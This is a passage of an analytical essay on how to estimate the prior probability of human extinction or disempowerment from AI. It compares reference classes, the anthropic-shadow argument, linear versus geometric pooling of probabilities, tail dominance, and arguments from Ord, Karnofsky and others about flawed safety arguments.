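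He also tried calculating a risk for each AI company, patent or publication. Treating each as a separate system with an independent chance of disaster raised his estimate of extinction risk by a factor of ten to a hundred. He notes that independence is unrealistic, since systems built in similar ways would probably fail in similar ways.

The takeover figures depend just as heavily on what counts as control. Governments own about 9% of global assets, but 99.9% of people are citizens of some state. Freitas-Groff halves both numbers to allow for uncertainty about AI's speed, which gives the range of 4.7% to 50%. People also give resources to governments willingly, which they might not do with AI. For AI's share of the economy, he extrapolates from the tasks that existing technology could automate, and admits that the same method would eventually give 100%.

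### Why survivors cannot observe their own extinction

All these records come from a world in which humans survived, since nobody would be here to count an eruption or an invention that had killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that historical records therefore make the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are.

The paper's main example is an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humans a 10% chance of survival. Out of 100 Earths, 50 would have no eruption, and humans would survive the eruption on only five of the other 50. That leaves 55 Earths with people on them, and only five of those, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their past. The true rate of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, people would never find one in their past, however common eruptions were. The paper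 concludes that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly end humanity.

If they are right, the estimates for inventions fail too. Anyone alive to make an estimate would look back on a run of inventions that hadn't killed everyone, so the length of the run would not be evidence of how dangerous inventions are.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), on the grounds that it ignores survival as evidence. Humans are more likely to last a long time if deadly eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias.

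Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods, an observed rate of 9.1%, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it and did. If the true rate is 50%, the probability of exactly this history is 11 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5^10, or about 0.05%. If the true rate is 9.1%, the same calculation gives about 3.9%. The history is therefore about 72 times more probable at the lower rate. The 10% chance of survival doesn't affect this ratio because it appears in both calculations.

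Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record and would have existed whether or not humans did. The Martian could have found humans extinct, so finding them alive is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human has the same record, and Thomas sees no reason for the human's estimate to differ merely because the human could not have found humans extinct.

In a comment on a forum post about *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a user named Trammell works through a smaller case. The yearly risk of extinction is either 50% or 10%, and the two are equally likely at the start. After one year of survival, the probability that the risk is 50% falls to about 36%, just as it would if any other event with the same odds had failed to happen.

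Lukas Finnveden replied that a small bias can return if there are several inhabited planets and people reason as though they were chosen at random from all observers. With two planets, the answer in Trammell's example rises from about 36% to 38.5%. Finnveden thinks this way of reasoning is unreasonable and doubts there is any sizeable bias. Trammell attributes the difference to a separate puzzle about how many observers there will ever be.

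Thomas's argument seems right, and it means that the formulas for inventions need no correction. The term (1−θ)^n is the probability of surviving n inventions, so it already counts survival as evidence. On Thomas's account, the figures also don't need adjusting for Freitas-Groff's worry that observation selection makes natural risks look too low compared with man-made ones.

### Historical rates of mass death

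Unlike human extinction, mass death has happened before. The yearly rates quoted earlier come from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The deadliest events on his list, going back to before 1500, are eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

Steinhardt found that the frequency of catastrophes killing at least a given share of people was roughly inversely proportional to that share, so catastrophes that kill at least ten times as many people are about a tenth as frequent. He used this curve to get a rate of 0.2% a year for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. At that rate, the chance of one is about 5% over 25 years and 9.5% over 50. These figures cover every cause, whereas Freitas-Groff's are for harm from AI.

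Steinhardt doesn't extend the curve to 100% of the population. Doing so would give an extinction rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 1% over fifty years. That rate is more than 170 times the limit that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite for natural causes, and humans would have had almost no chance of surviving 200,000 years of it. So the curve must drop off somewhere before extinction, unless the modern world is far more dangerous than the past.

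No technology has directly caused a catastrophe on Steinhardt's list, although many have come into use, so he starts with a low estimate for any new technology. He raises it for AI because AI can copy itself and adapt, as epidemics do, and coordinate, as armies do. The historical rate gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and he expects AI to add about 10 percentage points. About two-thirds of his total therefore comes from his judgment about AI.

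## How the choice of average changes the result

Freitas-Groff averaged his estimates of extinction risk in two ways. For the first fifty years after superhuman AI, the arithmetic mean was 3.75% and the geometric mean was 0.032%. Both used the same reference classes, but the arithmetic mean is about 116 times the geometric mean.

### Three ways to average

Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

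pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

None of the weights is negative, and they add up to 1. Geometric pooling takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds, where each o is p/(1 − p), and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

This amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so some authors call it log-odds averaging or logarithmic pooling. The third rule, the median, takes the middle probability of the sorted inputs.

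The table applies each rule, with equal weights, to the five classes for which Freitas-Groff gives fifty-year extinction figures. He had already averaged the several estimates within each class both ways, so there are two sets of inputs.

| Rule across classes | Using each class's arithmetic mean | Using each class's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.6% | 0.70% |
| Median | 2.3% | 0.14% |
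| Geometric | 0.48% | 0.087% |

Changing the averaging rule across classes lowers 2.6% to 0.48%, a factor of about five. Changing it within classes as well lowers the result to 0.087%, another factor of five to six. The remaining factor of about four comes from his weights, which favour the classes with the highest and lowest arithmetic means (newly dominant species and other extinction threats). These weights raise the linear result and lower the geometric one.

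The median depends heavily here on which classes are listed. Three of the five arithmetic means are above 2%, and the other two are below 0.1%. If Freitas-Groff had listed two more classes with very low rates, the median would have dropped from 2.3% to 0.07%, while the linear average would have dropped only to about 1.9%.

### What each rule assumes

Linear pooling is exactly right when one of several cases applies, nobody knows which, and each weight is the chance that its case applies. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives this from the law of total probability, which multiplies the chance of each case by the probability of the event in that case, then adds the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the right guide to AI is the species class, which gives a risk of 6.7%, and a 50% chance that it is other extinction threats, which give a risk of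 0.005%. The overall risk is then about 3.35%.

Geometric pooling treats the inputs as opinions about a single question that need reconciling. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* illustrates how this differs from arithmetic pooling with a coin of unknown bias. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and a colleague sees 30 in another 100 tosses of the same coin. Each of you has a distribution over the possible biases. The arithmetic mean of these distributions has two humps, one near 70% and one near 30%. The geometric mean has a single hump at 50%, as if you had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. The centre is right, but the hump is too wide because there were 200 tosses.

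Although a prior with two peaks makes little sense for a single coin, it makes more sense for reference classes, because the records of asteroids and of dominant species come from different processes. If AI resembles one of them, the risk is either high or very low, and the records give no reason to expect a value in between.

Even if two records come from the same process, a forecaster shouldn't necessarily take the geometric mean of the final probabilities. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that when the samples are the same size and the shared prior is a Beta distribution, pooling the two distributions geometrically gives the arithmetic mean of the two predictions. Suppose 10 out of 100 inventions in one record caused a disaster, and none out of 100 in another. Laplace's rule puts the risk from the next invention at 11/102, or 10.8%, on the first record and 1/102, or 1.0%, on the second. Pooling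 the distributions geometrically gives 6/102, or 5.9%, the arithmetic mean. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 3.3%.

### Pooling before or after an update

Ann's default prior for a catastrophe is 1%, and Ben's is 0.01%. They decide to pool their views with equal weights, then see evidence that both consider 100 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. They can pool their priors and update the result, or update separately and then pool.

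| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34% | 26% |
| Geometric | 9.1% | 9.1% |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether you update on evidence before or after pooling. Geometric pooling has this property because the evidence multiplies each set of odds by the same likelihood ratio L. In the pool, L appears as L^w₁ × L^w₂, which equals L because the weights add up to 1. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, no other rule has this property. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish) later described every rule that does.

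Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without this property, someone could influence a group's opinion by choosing when to release evidence. But they find the extra conditions that single out geometric pooling technical and not very compelling in themselves.

Linear pooling failed the test above only because the weights stayed fixed. If the weights are the chances that Ann or Ben is right, the evidence should change them too. Ann had considered a catastrophe more likely, which made the evidence about twice as probable on her view as on Ben's, so her weight should rise from 50% to 66%. With the new weights, updating first and then pooling also gives 34%.

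Genest's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio, but we have no reason to expect this of people who use different reference classes. For example, evidence that an AI pursues its own goals should raise the odds of catastrophe for someone who starts from the asteroid class, but not for someone who chose the species class because they already expected AI to have such goals.

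### Splitting and merging outcomes

Suppose one source gives a 10% chance of extinction, an 80% chance of disempowerment without extinction, and a 10% chance of neither. Another source gives 10%, 10% and 80% for the same outcomes. Both put the chance of extinction at 10%, so the linear average is also 10%.

Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the two sources' probabilities for each outcome, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. With three outcomes, this gives a 15% chance of extinction, even though both sources put it at 10%. Merging the two outcomes without extinction into one brings the answer back to 10%.

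Linear pooling avoids this because it satisfies marginalisation, which means that merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. Dietrich and List explain that, with at least three outcomes, linear pooling is the only kind of rule that both satisfies marginalisation and leaves unanimous opinions unchanged.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses a similar example as its first objection to geometric pooling. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds for one event at a time gives each event 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. Scaling the results up to total 100% makes the probability of the first event depend on whether anyone asked about the other two.

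This matters for AI because some forecasters ask only about extinction, while others ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. The pooled probability of extinction shouldn't change just because someone also asked about disempowerment.

### Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds

Freitas-Groff credits the geometric mean of odds to the researcher Jaime Sevilla, who recommended it in 2021 as the default way to combine forecasts because of its accuracy, its external Bayesianity and its response to extreme predictions.

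Ville Satopää and colleagues studied about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions and found that geometric pooling was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. A later comparison used 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

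| Rule | Recent forecasts weighted more | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Linear | 0.122 | 0.138 |

Geometric pooling did best in both columns, but the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of pooling rule. Linear pooling with good weights did better than geometric pooling with equal weights.

Other evidence is mixed. An older experiment by David Seaver found little difference between the rules, although its forecasts were between 5% and 95%, where the rules give similar answers. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that linear pooling often outperforms more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) favors log-odds averaging for repeated runs of an AI forecaster, but on empirical rather than theoretical grounds.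 One advantage is that a failed run changes the average less. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the arithmetic mean falls by nine percentage points and the log-odds mean by about four.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could together match a stronger one. In 11 of 16 comparisons, at least one pair did so when its forecasts were combined by linear pooling, with weights learned from earlier questions. Nobody can learn weights for an AI catastrophe this way, because there are no outcomes to learn from.

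These tests also provide little evidence about accuracy at very small probabilities. If the true risk were 0.032%, someone who always forecast 3.75% would have an expected Brier score only about 0.0014 worse than a perfectly calibrated forecaster's. The gap between linear and geometric pooling on Metaculus was at least four times as large. A rule could therefore score best on Metaculus and still be off by a factor of 100 for rare events.

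Sevilla's argument about extreme predictions applies directly to small probabilities. If an outsider puts the chance of an event at 10% and a better-informed insider puts it at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. The mean is still about 5% if the insider says 0.01%, although the insider would then have much stronger evidence. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

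But this example assumes that the person with the lower number knows more. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case where the opposite is true. Two experts predict a sequence of 20 coin tosses. One treats every sequence as equally likely, so each has a probability of about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one sequence. The first expert's probability for that sequence is far more extreme, but only the second expert seems to know anything special about the coin.

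Low base rates for extinction seem closer to the coin example than to Sevilla's insider. The rate for asteroids is tiny because large asteroids rarely hit the Earth, not because anyone has strong evidence that AI is safe.

### Inputs of zero

Geometric pooling is very sensitive to its lowest input. Suppose the figure for other extinction threats were a million times smaller, about 1 in 18.5 billion. With equal weights on the five classes' arithmetic means, the geometric result would fall from 0.48% to 0.03%, while the linear result would stay at 2.6%.

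If one source gives 0%, the geometric result is 0% however high the others are, as long as none gives 100%. If another source does give 100%, the result is undefined because the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for sources that give every possibility a probability above zero.

Several of Freitas-Groff's estimates are zero, such as the one for the effect of introduced herbivores on bird extinctions. Before taking a geometric mean, he replaces each zero with the next lowest estimate in the class, a step he calls winsorising. For the species class over a newcomer's whole lifetime, he replaces zero with 0.035%, his projection of the share of all mammal species that will die out because of an average primate species.

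Replacing each zero allows the calculation to continue, but the replacement is unrelated to the evidence behind the zero. For existing AI, the zeros come from the normal and lognormal distributions, while the next lowest estimates come from the Pareto distribution, which has a much fatter tail.

For existing AI, his geometric mean of odds is 0.139%, while his arithmetic mean is 0.072%. For risks this small, the geometric mean of odds should not exceed the arithmetic mean of the same estimates. The discrepancy probably arises because he replaced the zeros only for the geometric mean, so the two averages used different inputs.

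The value that replaces a zero also matters. With five equally weighted inputs, using one in a billion instead of one in a million lowers the geometric result by a factor of about four. When a zero comes from a short record with no events, I would replace it with an estimate based on the length of that record, such as Laplace's or Jeffreys's. These estimates also depend on a starting assumption, but that assumption is explicit.

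### Extremising

Some forecasters push a pooled probability further from 50%, which is known as extremising. They raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^γ

With γ = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and one of 30% becomes 22%.

The justification is that different people may have different evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each put the chance of an event at 90%. If each expert started from a much lower prior and reached 90% using evidence the others lack, their combined evidence supports a figure above 90%. If they all used the same evidence, the figure should stay at 90%.

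The correct adjustment to an average depends on the prior the forecasters started from. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with a shared prior use independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If their prior was 50%, each found evidence against the event, and the combined answer is 10%. If their prior was 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined answer is 50%. Extremising away from 50% would lower the forecast in both cases, which is the wrong direction in the second.

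Extremising has still worked fairly well in practice. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives a theoretical reason: when forecasters have different amounts of information, moving their average forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. *Aggregating forecasts*, an earlier note by Sevilla, reports that the best value of γ in Satopää and colleagues' data was between 1.2 and 3.9.

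On Metaculus, γ = 2.5 was too strong, but about 1.5 improved the results. This may be partly because forecasters were too cautious, and they became much less so after 2020. Sevilla got better results by pushing forecasts away from 36%, the share of Metaculus questions that had resolved as "yes", but he took that share from the same questions he was testing, which gave the method an unfair advantage.

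Extremising with γ = 1.5 would cut the geometric result from 0.48% to 0.034%. I can't see a good reason to extremise reference classes. Two classes with low rates don't give separate evidence that AI is safe, as two experts might. Nobody knows what rate to push away from, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to help choose γ. Sevilla himself would not extremise one person's estimates from several different approaches.

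### Why classes differ from forecasters

A forecaster's probability is usually a final opinion, which may already reflect base rates, arguments about AI and other forecasters' views. A reference class gives only the probability that would be right if AI resembled the cases in that class. The asteroid rate, for example, doesn't reflect what humans did to megafauna.

That makes linear pooling the better rule for reference classes, provided the weights are the chances that each class is the right guide. Sevilla similarly recommended averaging probabilities linearly when they come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, though he preferred geometric pooling for experts' overall opinions. He also favoured the arithmetic mean for extinction estimates from different curves fitted to the same data. The main uncertainty was whether the distribution had a fat tail, and he thought the average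 should reflect that.

The argument is not conclusive, because reference classes can overlap. AI could be like a new species in some ways and like an ordinary technology in others, and its true risk could then be higher than both classes' rates or lower than both. None of the three rules can give an answer outside the range of its inputs.

Linear pooling is also vulnerable to a high number that reflects ignorance. The figure for past technologies is high partly because Jeffreys's rule starts at 50%. Geometric pooling would reduce its influence, much as it does with a failed run of an AI forecaster, but it would also reduce the influence of a high number backed by good evidence. It seems better to correct the doubtful estimate or give it less weight.

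For someone who accepts Freitas-Groff's inputs and weights, 3.75% is a better prior than 0.032%. The 3.75% figure, a linear average, depends heavily on the highest inputs. But if there is a real chance that the species class is the right guide, a very low rate for asteroids doesn't eliminate that chance.

Geometric pooling may still be useful at other stages. Two people who have each weighed all the classes and settled on a prior for the same outcome and date could use it to reach a compromise. It might also suit combining two noisy measurements of the same rate within a class. It is less suitable for combining the human record with the average for all primates, because using each figure depends on a different view of which newcomers AI resembles.

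## Why the most pessimistic class dominates a weighted average

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% of the weight to a reference class in which half of all cases end in human extinction, and 90% to a class in which 0.01% do. The linear average is:

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 0.01% = 5% + 0.009% ≈ 5.01%

The first class has a tenth of the weight but contributes 99.8% of the total. This is tail dominance, in which one high-probability class accounts for nearly all of a weighted average. Geometric pooling of the same inputs gives about 0.025%, some 200 times lower than the weighted average.

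### A lower bound on the average

Tail dominance follows from the fact that weights and probabilities are never negative. A linear average adds up each class's weight times its probability, and dropping terms from such a sum can't make it larger. Dropping every term except the one for the highest class gives:

pooled probability ≥ weight of the highest class × its probability

If a reference class with a 50% catastrophe rate gets 10% of the weight, the combined prior can't be below 5%. Adding a thousand classes with a rate of zero wouldn't lower that minimum, as long as the 50% class kept its 10% weight.

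The bound also limits how much weight someone with a low prior can give a pessimistic class. If their prior for extinction is 0.01%, they can give a class with a 50% rate a weight of at most 0.02% (0.01% ÷ 50%), or 1 in 5,000. The species class gives a rate of 50% when humans are its only member. So this person must be almost certain that AI doesn't resemble humans in the relevant way, and the rarity of asteroid impacts doesn't justify that certainty.

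### Which inputs matter

The table changes one input of the example at a time.

| Change | Linear average |
|---|---|
| None | 5.01% |
| Low rate falls from 0.01% to zero | 5.00% |
| Low rate rises tenfold, to 0.1% | 5.09% |
| High rate falls from 50% to 25% | 2.51% |
| Weight on the high class falls from 10% to 5% | 2.51% |
| Weight on the high class rises from 10% to 20% | 10.01% |

Years of work on the frequency of asteroids and supernovae would barely change this forecast. The low rate would have to rise to about 5.6%, more than 550 times its starting value, for its class to contribute as much as the high class. The weight on the high class is usually a rough judgment. Few people could say with confidence why it should be 10% instead of 5% or 20%, yet raising it from 5% to 20% roughly quadruples the forecast.

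Freitas-Groff's classes show a milder version of the same effect. With equal weights on his five arithmetic means for extinction, the species class contributes 52% of the total, past technologies 30% and product defects 18%. Other extinction threats and existing AI together contribute 0.6%, so whether asteroids or biological weapons are the better comparison hardly affects this average.

### When a calculation might be wrong

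A similar problem arises when there is only one estimate and it is very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure is the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

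P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This is a linear average of two cases, weighted by the chance that the argument is sound and the chance that it is flawed. Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and about 99.9% of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

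Most arguments probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting. The error can be in the background theory, the model built from it or the calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

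The paper's main case is the particle collider. Some people feared that a collider might destroy the Earth by making a black hole or by converting the planet into "strange matter", a hypothetical form that might be more stable than ordinary matter. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived.

For an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, physicists used cosmic rays to put the risk from strange matter below 1 in 500 million per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit they had calculated.

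The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as a case where a safety argument was shown to be flawed. If Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, the mistake may have been in the correction instead, but either way experts made a mistake about a risk they had good reason to take seriously.

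For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, Ord and colleagues asked what its supporters would have to believe. They kept only the second term of the formula, which gives a lower bound just like the one for reference classes:

P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability that the safety argument is seriously flawed and a disaster kills everyone must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. "Probing the Improbable" calls it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concludes that the safety report shouldn't be the last word.

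The physicists were far more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety analysis of black holes at the LHC, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the overall probability could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶.

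The weak point in applying the formula is the chance of disaster given a flaw. A flaw in a proof that the collider is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous, and most flaws would leave it as harmless as before. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery. Suppose Bob holds one of a million tickets, and there is a 10% chance that you have misunderstood how the draw works. Someone may have rigged it, but you have no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is still one in a million. The possibility of error raises an estimate only if the probability without the argument would have been higher.

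That condition holds for AI. Using the asteroid class's low base rate assumes that the class is the right guide, and someone who rejects it has to turn to species, technologies or another class with a higher rate. The chance that the asteroid class is the wrong guide is also much larger than one in a thousand. Nobody has shown that AI is as unlikely to kill everyone as an asteroid is, so a rate of 0.005% for other extinction threats can't justify a prior anywhere near that low.

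Additional arguments can reduce the problem if they don't all depend on the same assumptions. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons why black holes at the LHC would be harmless. They should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Someone who wants a very low prior for AI catastrophe would similarly need several reasons for safety, each of which would hold even if the others failed.

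### The same bound for survival

The chance of survival is also a weighted average, so the bound applies to it as well:

chance of survival ≥ weight of the most optimistic class × its chance of survival

Suppose a forecaster puts 90% of the weight on a class in which 99.99% of cases end in extinction and 10% on a class in which half do. The chance of survival is 5.01%. The more optimistic class supplies 99.8% of that, so refining the 99.99% figure would barely change the forecast.

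Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one. If someone has a detailed argument that AI will certainly kill everyone, but accepts a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and an even chance of survival if it is, they can't put the probability of extinction above 95%.

The pessimistic class therefore dominates only when catastrophe is the rarer outcome. In the original example, a class with a 50% risk of catastrophe gets 10% of the weight, and a class with a 0.01% risk gets 90%. The weighted average gives humanity a 95% chance of survival, and the low-risk class contributes nearly all of it.

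### Inventing a frightening class

If one class with a high rate can dominate the average, anyone can raise the average by thinking of another. For example, the class of inventions that wipe out their inventors has an extinction rate of 100% by definition. Giving it 10% of the weight, and scaling down the other weights proportionally, would raise the average in the original example from 5.01% to 14.5%. Someone who wanted a lower average could invent a class with a rate of zero, but at the same 10% weight it would lower the average only to 4.5%.

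In a blog post written as Anders3 (2008), Sandberg himself conceded that people can't ignore barely possible risks when the stakes are global. He also conceded that the set of such risks is so large and fuzzy that there is no rational way to tell which ones can be ignored.

The objection succeeds against anyone who gives every class on a list equal weight. Adding the invented class to Freitas-Groff's five arithmetic means would raise their unweighted average from 2.6% to 18.8%. The objection is much weaker if each class is weighted by the probability that it is the right guide to AI, because proposing a class isn't evidence that it is. The correct weight for the class of inventions that wipe out their inventors is the probability that AI will wipe out its inventors. The forecaster was trying to find that number, so the class can't supply any information about it.

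The weights must also add up to 100%. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, criticised the habit of giving every doubtful claim a moderate probability for fear of seeming overconfident. He pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can't total more than 1. If 200 people each invent a frightening class and ask for a modest 1% weight, the total is 200%. Even if the real classes get nothing, the invented ones can average at most 0.5% each.

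Near-duplicate models cause a similar problem. In a comment on a GiveWell post, Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined modelling something in two ways, A and B, and then adding a slight variation on A. The variation contains very little new information but can change the combined answer a lot. If A gives 50% and B gives 0.01%, their equal-weight average is 25%, and counting a near-copy of A as a third model raises it to 33%. Cotton-Barratt suggested dividing A's weight between the two versions, which keeps the average at 25%.

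A reference class should get more weight if its rate comes from real cases and those cases share the features that might make AI dangerous. The species class is based on real extinctions, although humans caused nearly all of them. A forecaster can also guard against bias by choosing the weight before looking up the rate. If a class implies that disasters should already have happened, years without one count against it.

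### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises an astronomically large benefit in return, such as saving 10⁵⁰ lives. The promise is almost certainly false, but if it has even a one in a million chance of being true, the expected benefit is 10⁴⁴ lives, so paying has the higher expected value. If the stranger is less believable than that, they can name a bigger number. A critic might say that a forecaster who lets an unlikely class supply 99.8% of the risk is making the same mistake as someone who pays the stranger.

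Unlike the mugger, who can raise the stakes without limit, a reference class cannot have a rate above 100%, so it can never add more to the average than its weight. A class with a weight of one in a million adds at most one in a million. The 5% in the original example depends on a weight of 10%, which is not a tiny chance.

Pascal's mugging can arise again when someone multiplies the probability of extinction by the value of what it would destroy. If the future might contain 10⁵⁰ lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing it seems to outweigh every ordinary concern. This is a problem about how to act on small probabilities, however the forecaster estimated them.

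*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the space shuttle *Challenger*, replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". This answers a critic who accepts those probabilities, but not one who thinks they are high only because of a reference class whose weight was never justified.

Ord and colleagues faced a related worry, that their argument might prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. For AI, people have proposed mechanisms by which building it could cause extinction. Some people also argue that AI could prevent other catastrophes, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel exactly.

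They also applied the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right answer is one in a million. The average is about one in ten million, which is another case of tail dominance. A critic who is 90% sure that the paper's method is mistaken should therefore still multiply the report's figure by about a hundred.

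### Cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell defends cluster thinking, which prevents any one model from dominating a decision. A sequence thinker builds a single model, puts a best guess into each part and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of each according to how robust it is, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive further learning. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more influence than if it had implied a factor of ten.

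Karnofsky's main reason is that long calculations are fragile. He cites Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which depends on ten claims that Hanson considered each 50% to 80% likely. If one of them should have had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the conclusion is badly wrong. Karnofsky also notes that when a system combines several forecasts, a component that differs from the others by a factor of ten billion is more likely to contain a coding error than an insight.

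*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* gives a formal version. Each model produces an estimate e and has an uncertainty u, the standard deviation of what the estimate might become if someone improved the model. With two uncorrelated models and normal distributions, the combined estimate is:

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Suppose the asteroid class gives 0.01%, with an uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points, and the species class gives 50%, with an uncertainty of 25 points. The combined estimate is about 0.01%. The species class has almost no effect, because the formula gives the asteroid class more than six million times as much weight. (Normal distributions suit probabilities near zero badly, so this is only an illustration.)

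But 0.01 points is only the uncertainty about how often asteroids strike. Karnofsky's u should cover every way the estimate might change, including the discovery that AI isn't much like an asteroid. If this raises the asteroid class's uncertainty to 25 points as well, the two classes get equal weight and the combined estimate is 25%. Cluster thinking therefore favours the low number only for someone who already has good reason to think asteroids are a robust guide to AI.

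In the comments on the GiveWell post, Nick Beckstead, a former employee, objected that the formula goes wrong when two models give precise but conflicting estimates. If one estimate is 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and the other is 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100, the formula gives 1,089, even though the second model implies that the answer is almost certainly far higher. Karnofsky found 1,089 reasonable because the first estimate has a much smaller uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt thought such a conflict shows that one of the models is badly wrong and that the truth probably isn't in between.

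Beckstead proposed giving each model a probability and taking the weighted average of their results. Karnofsky agreed with this for mutually exclusive models of the world, only one of which is best, but thought that people more often have several overlapping ways of looking at one problem. Whether the two disagree about reference classes therefore depends on which description fits those classes. To the extent that the classes are rival answers to what AI will be like, even Karnofsky would use the linear weighted average, and the most pessimistic class would dominate it.

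He also presents cluster thinking as a way to reach good decisions, and it may leave someone without settled beliefs about probabilities. He denies that it turns uncertain probabilities into very low ones. A funder could use it to avoid relying entirely on one speculative argument and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

Cluster thinking has a drawback even as a guide to decisions. Robert Wiblin commented that it probably fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures will occur where the stakes are highest, because it ignores how large they are. Beckstead thought one uncertain argument that an action could cause a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh several firmer arguments about manners and company policy. Karnofsky replied that a moderately certain argument can matter a lot if it concerns something important, and that only extremely uncertain arguments must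 never decide the matter. He doesn't say how uncertain he would consider an argument like the one from the species class.

### Reading the distribution instead of the mean

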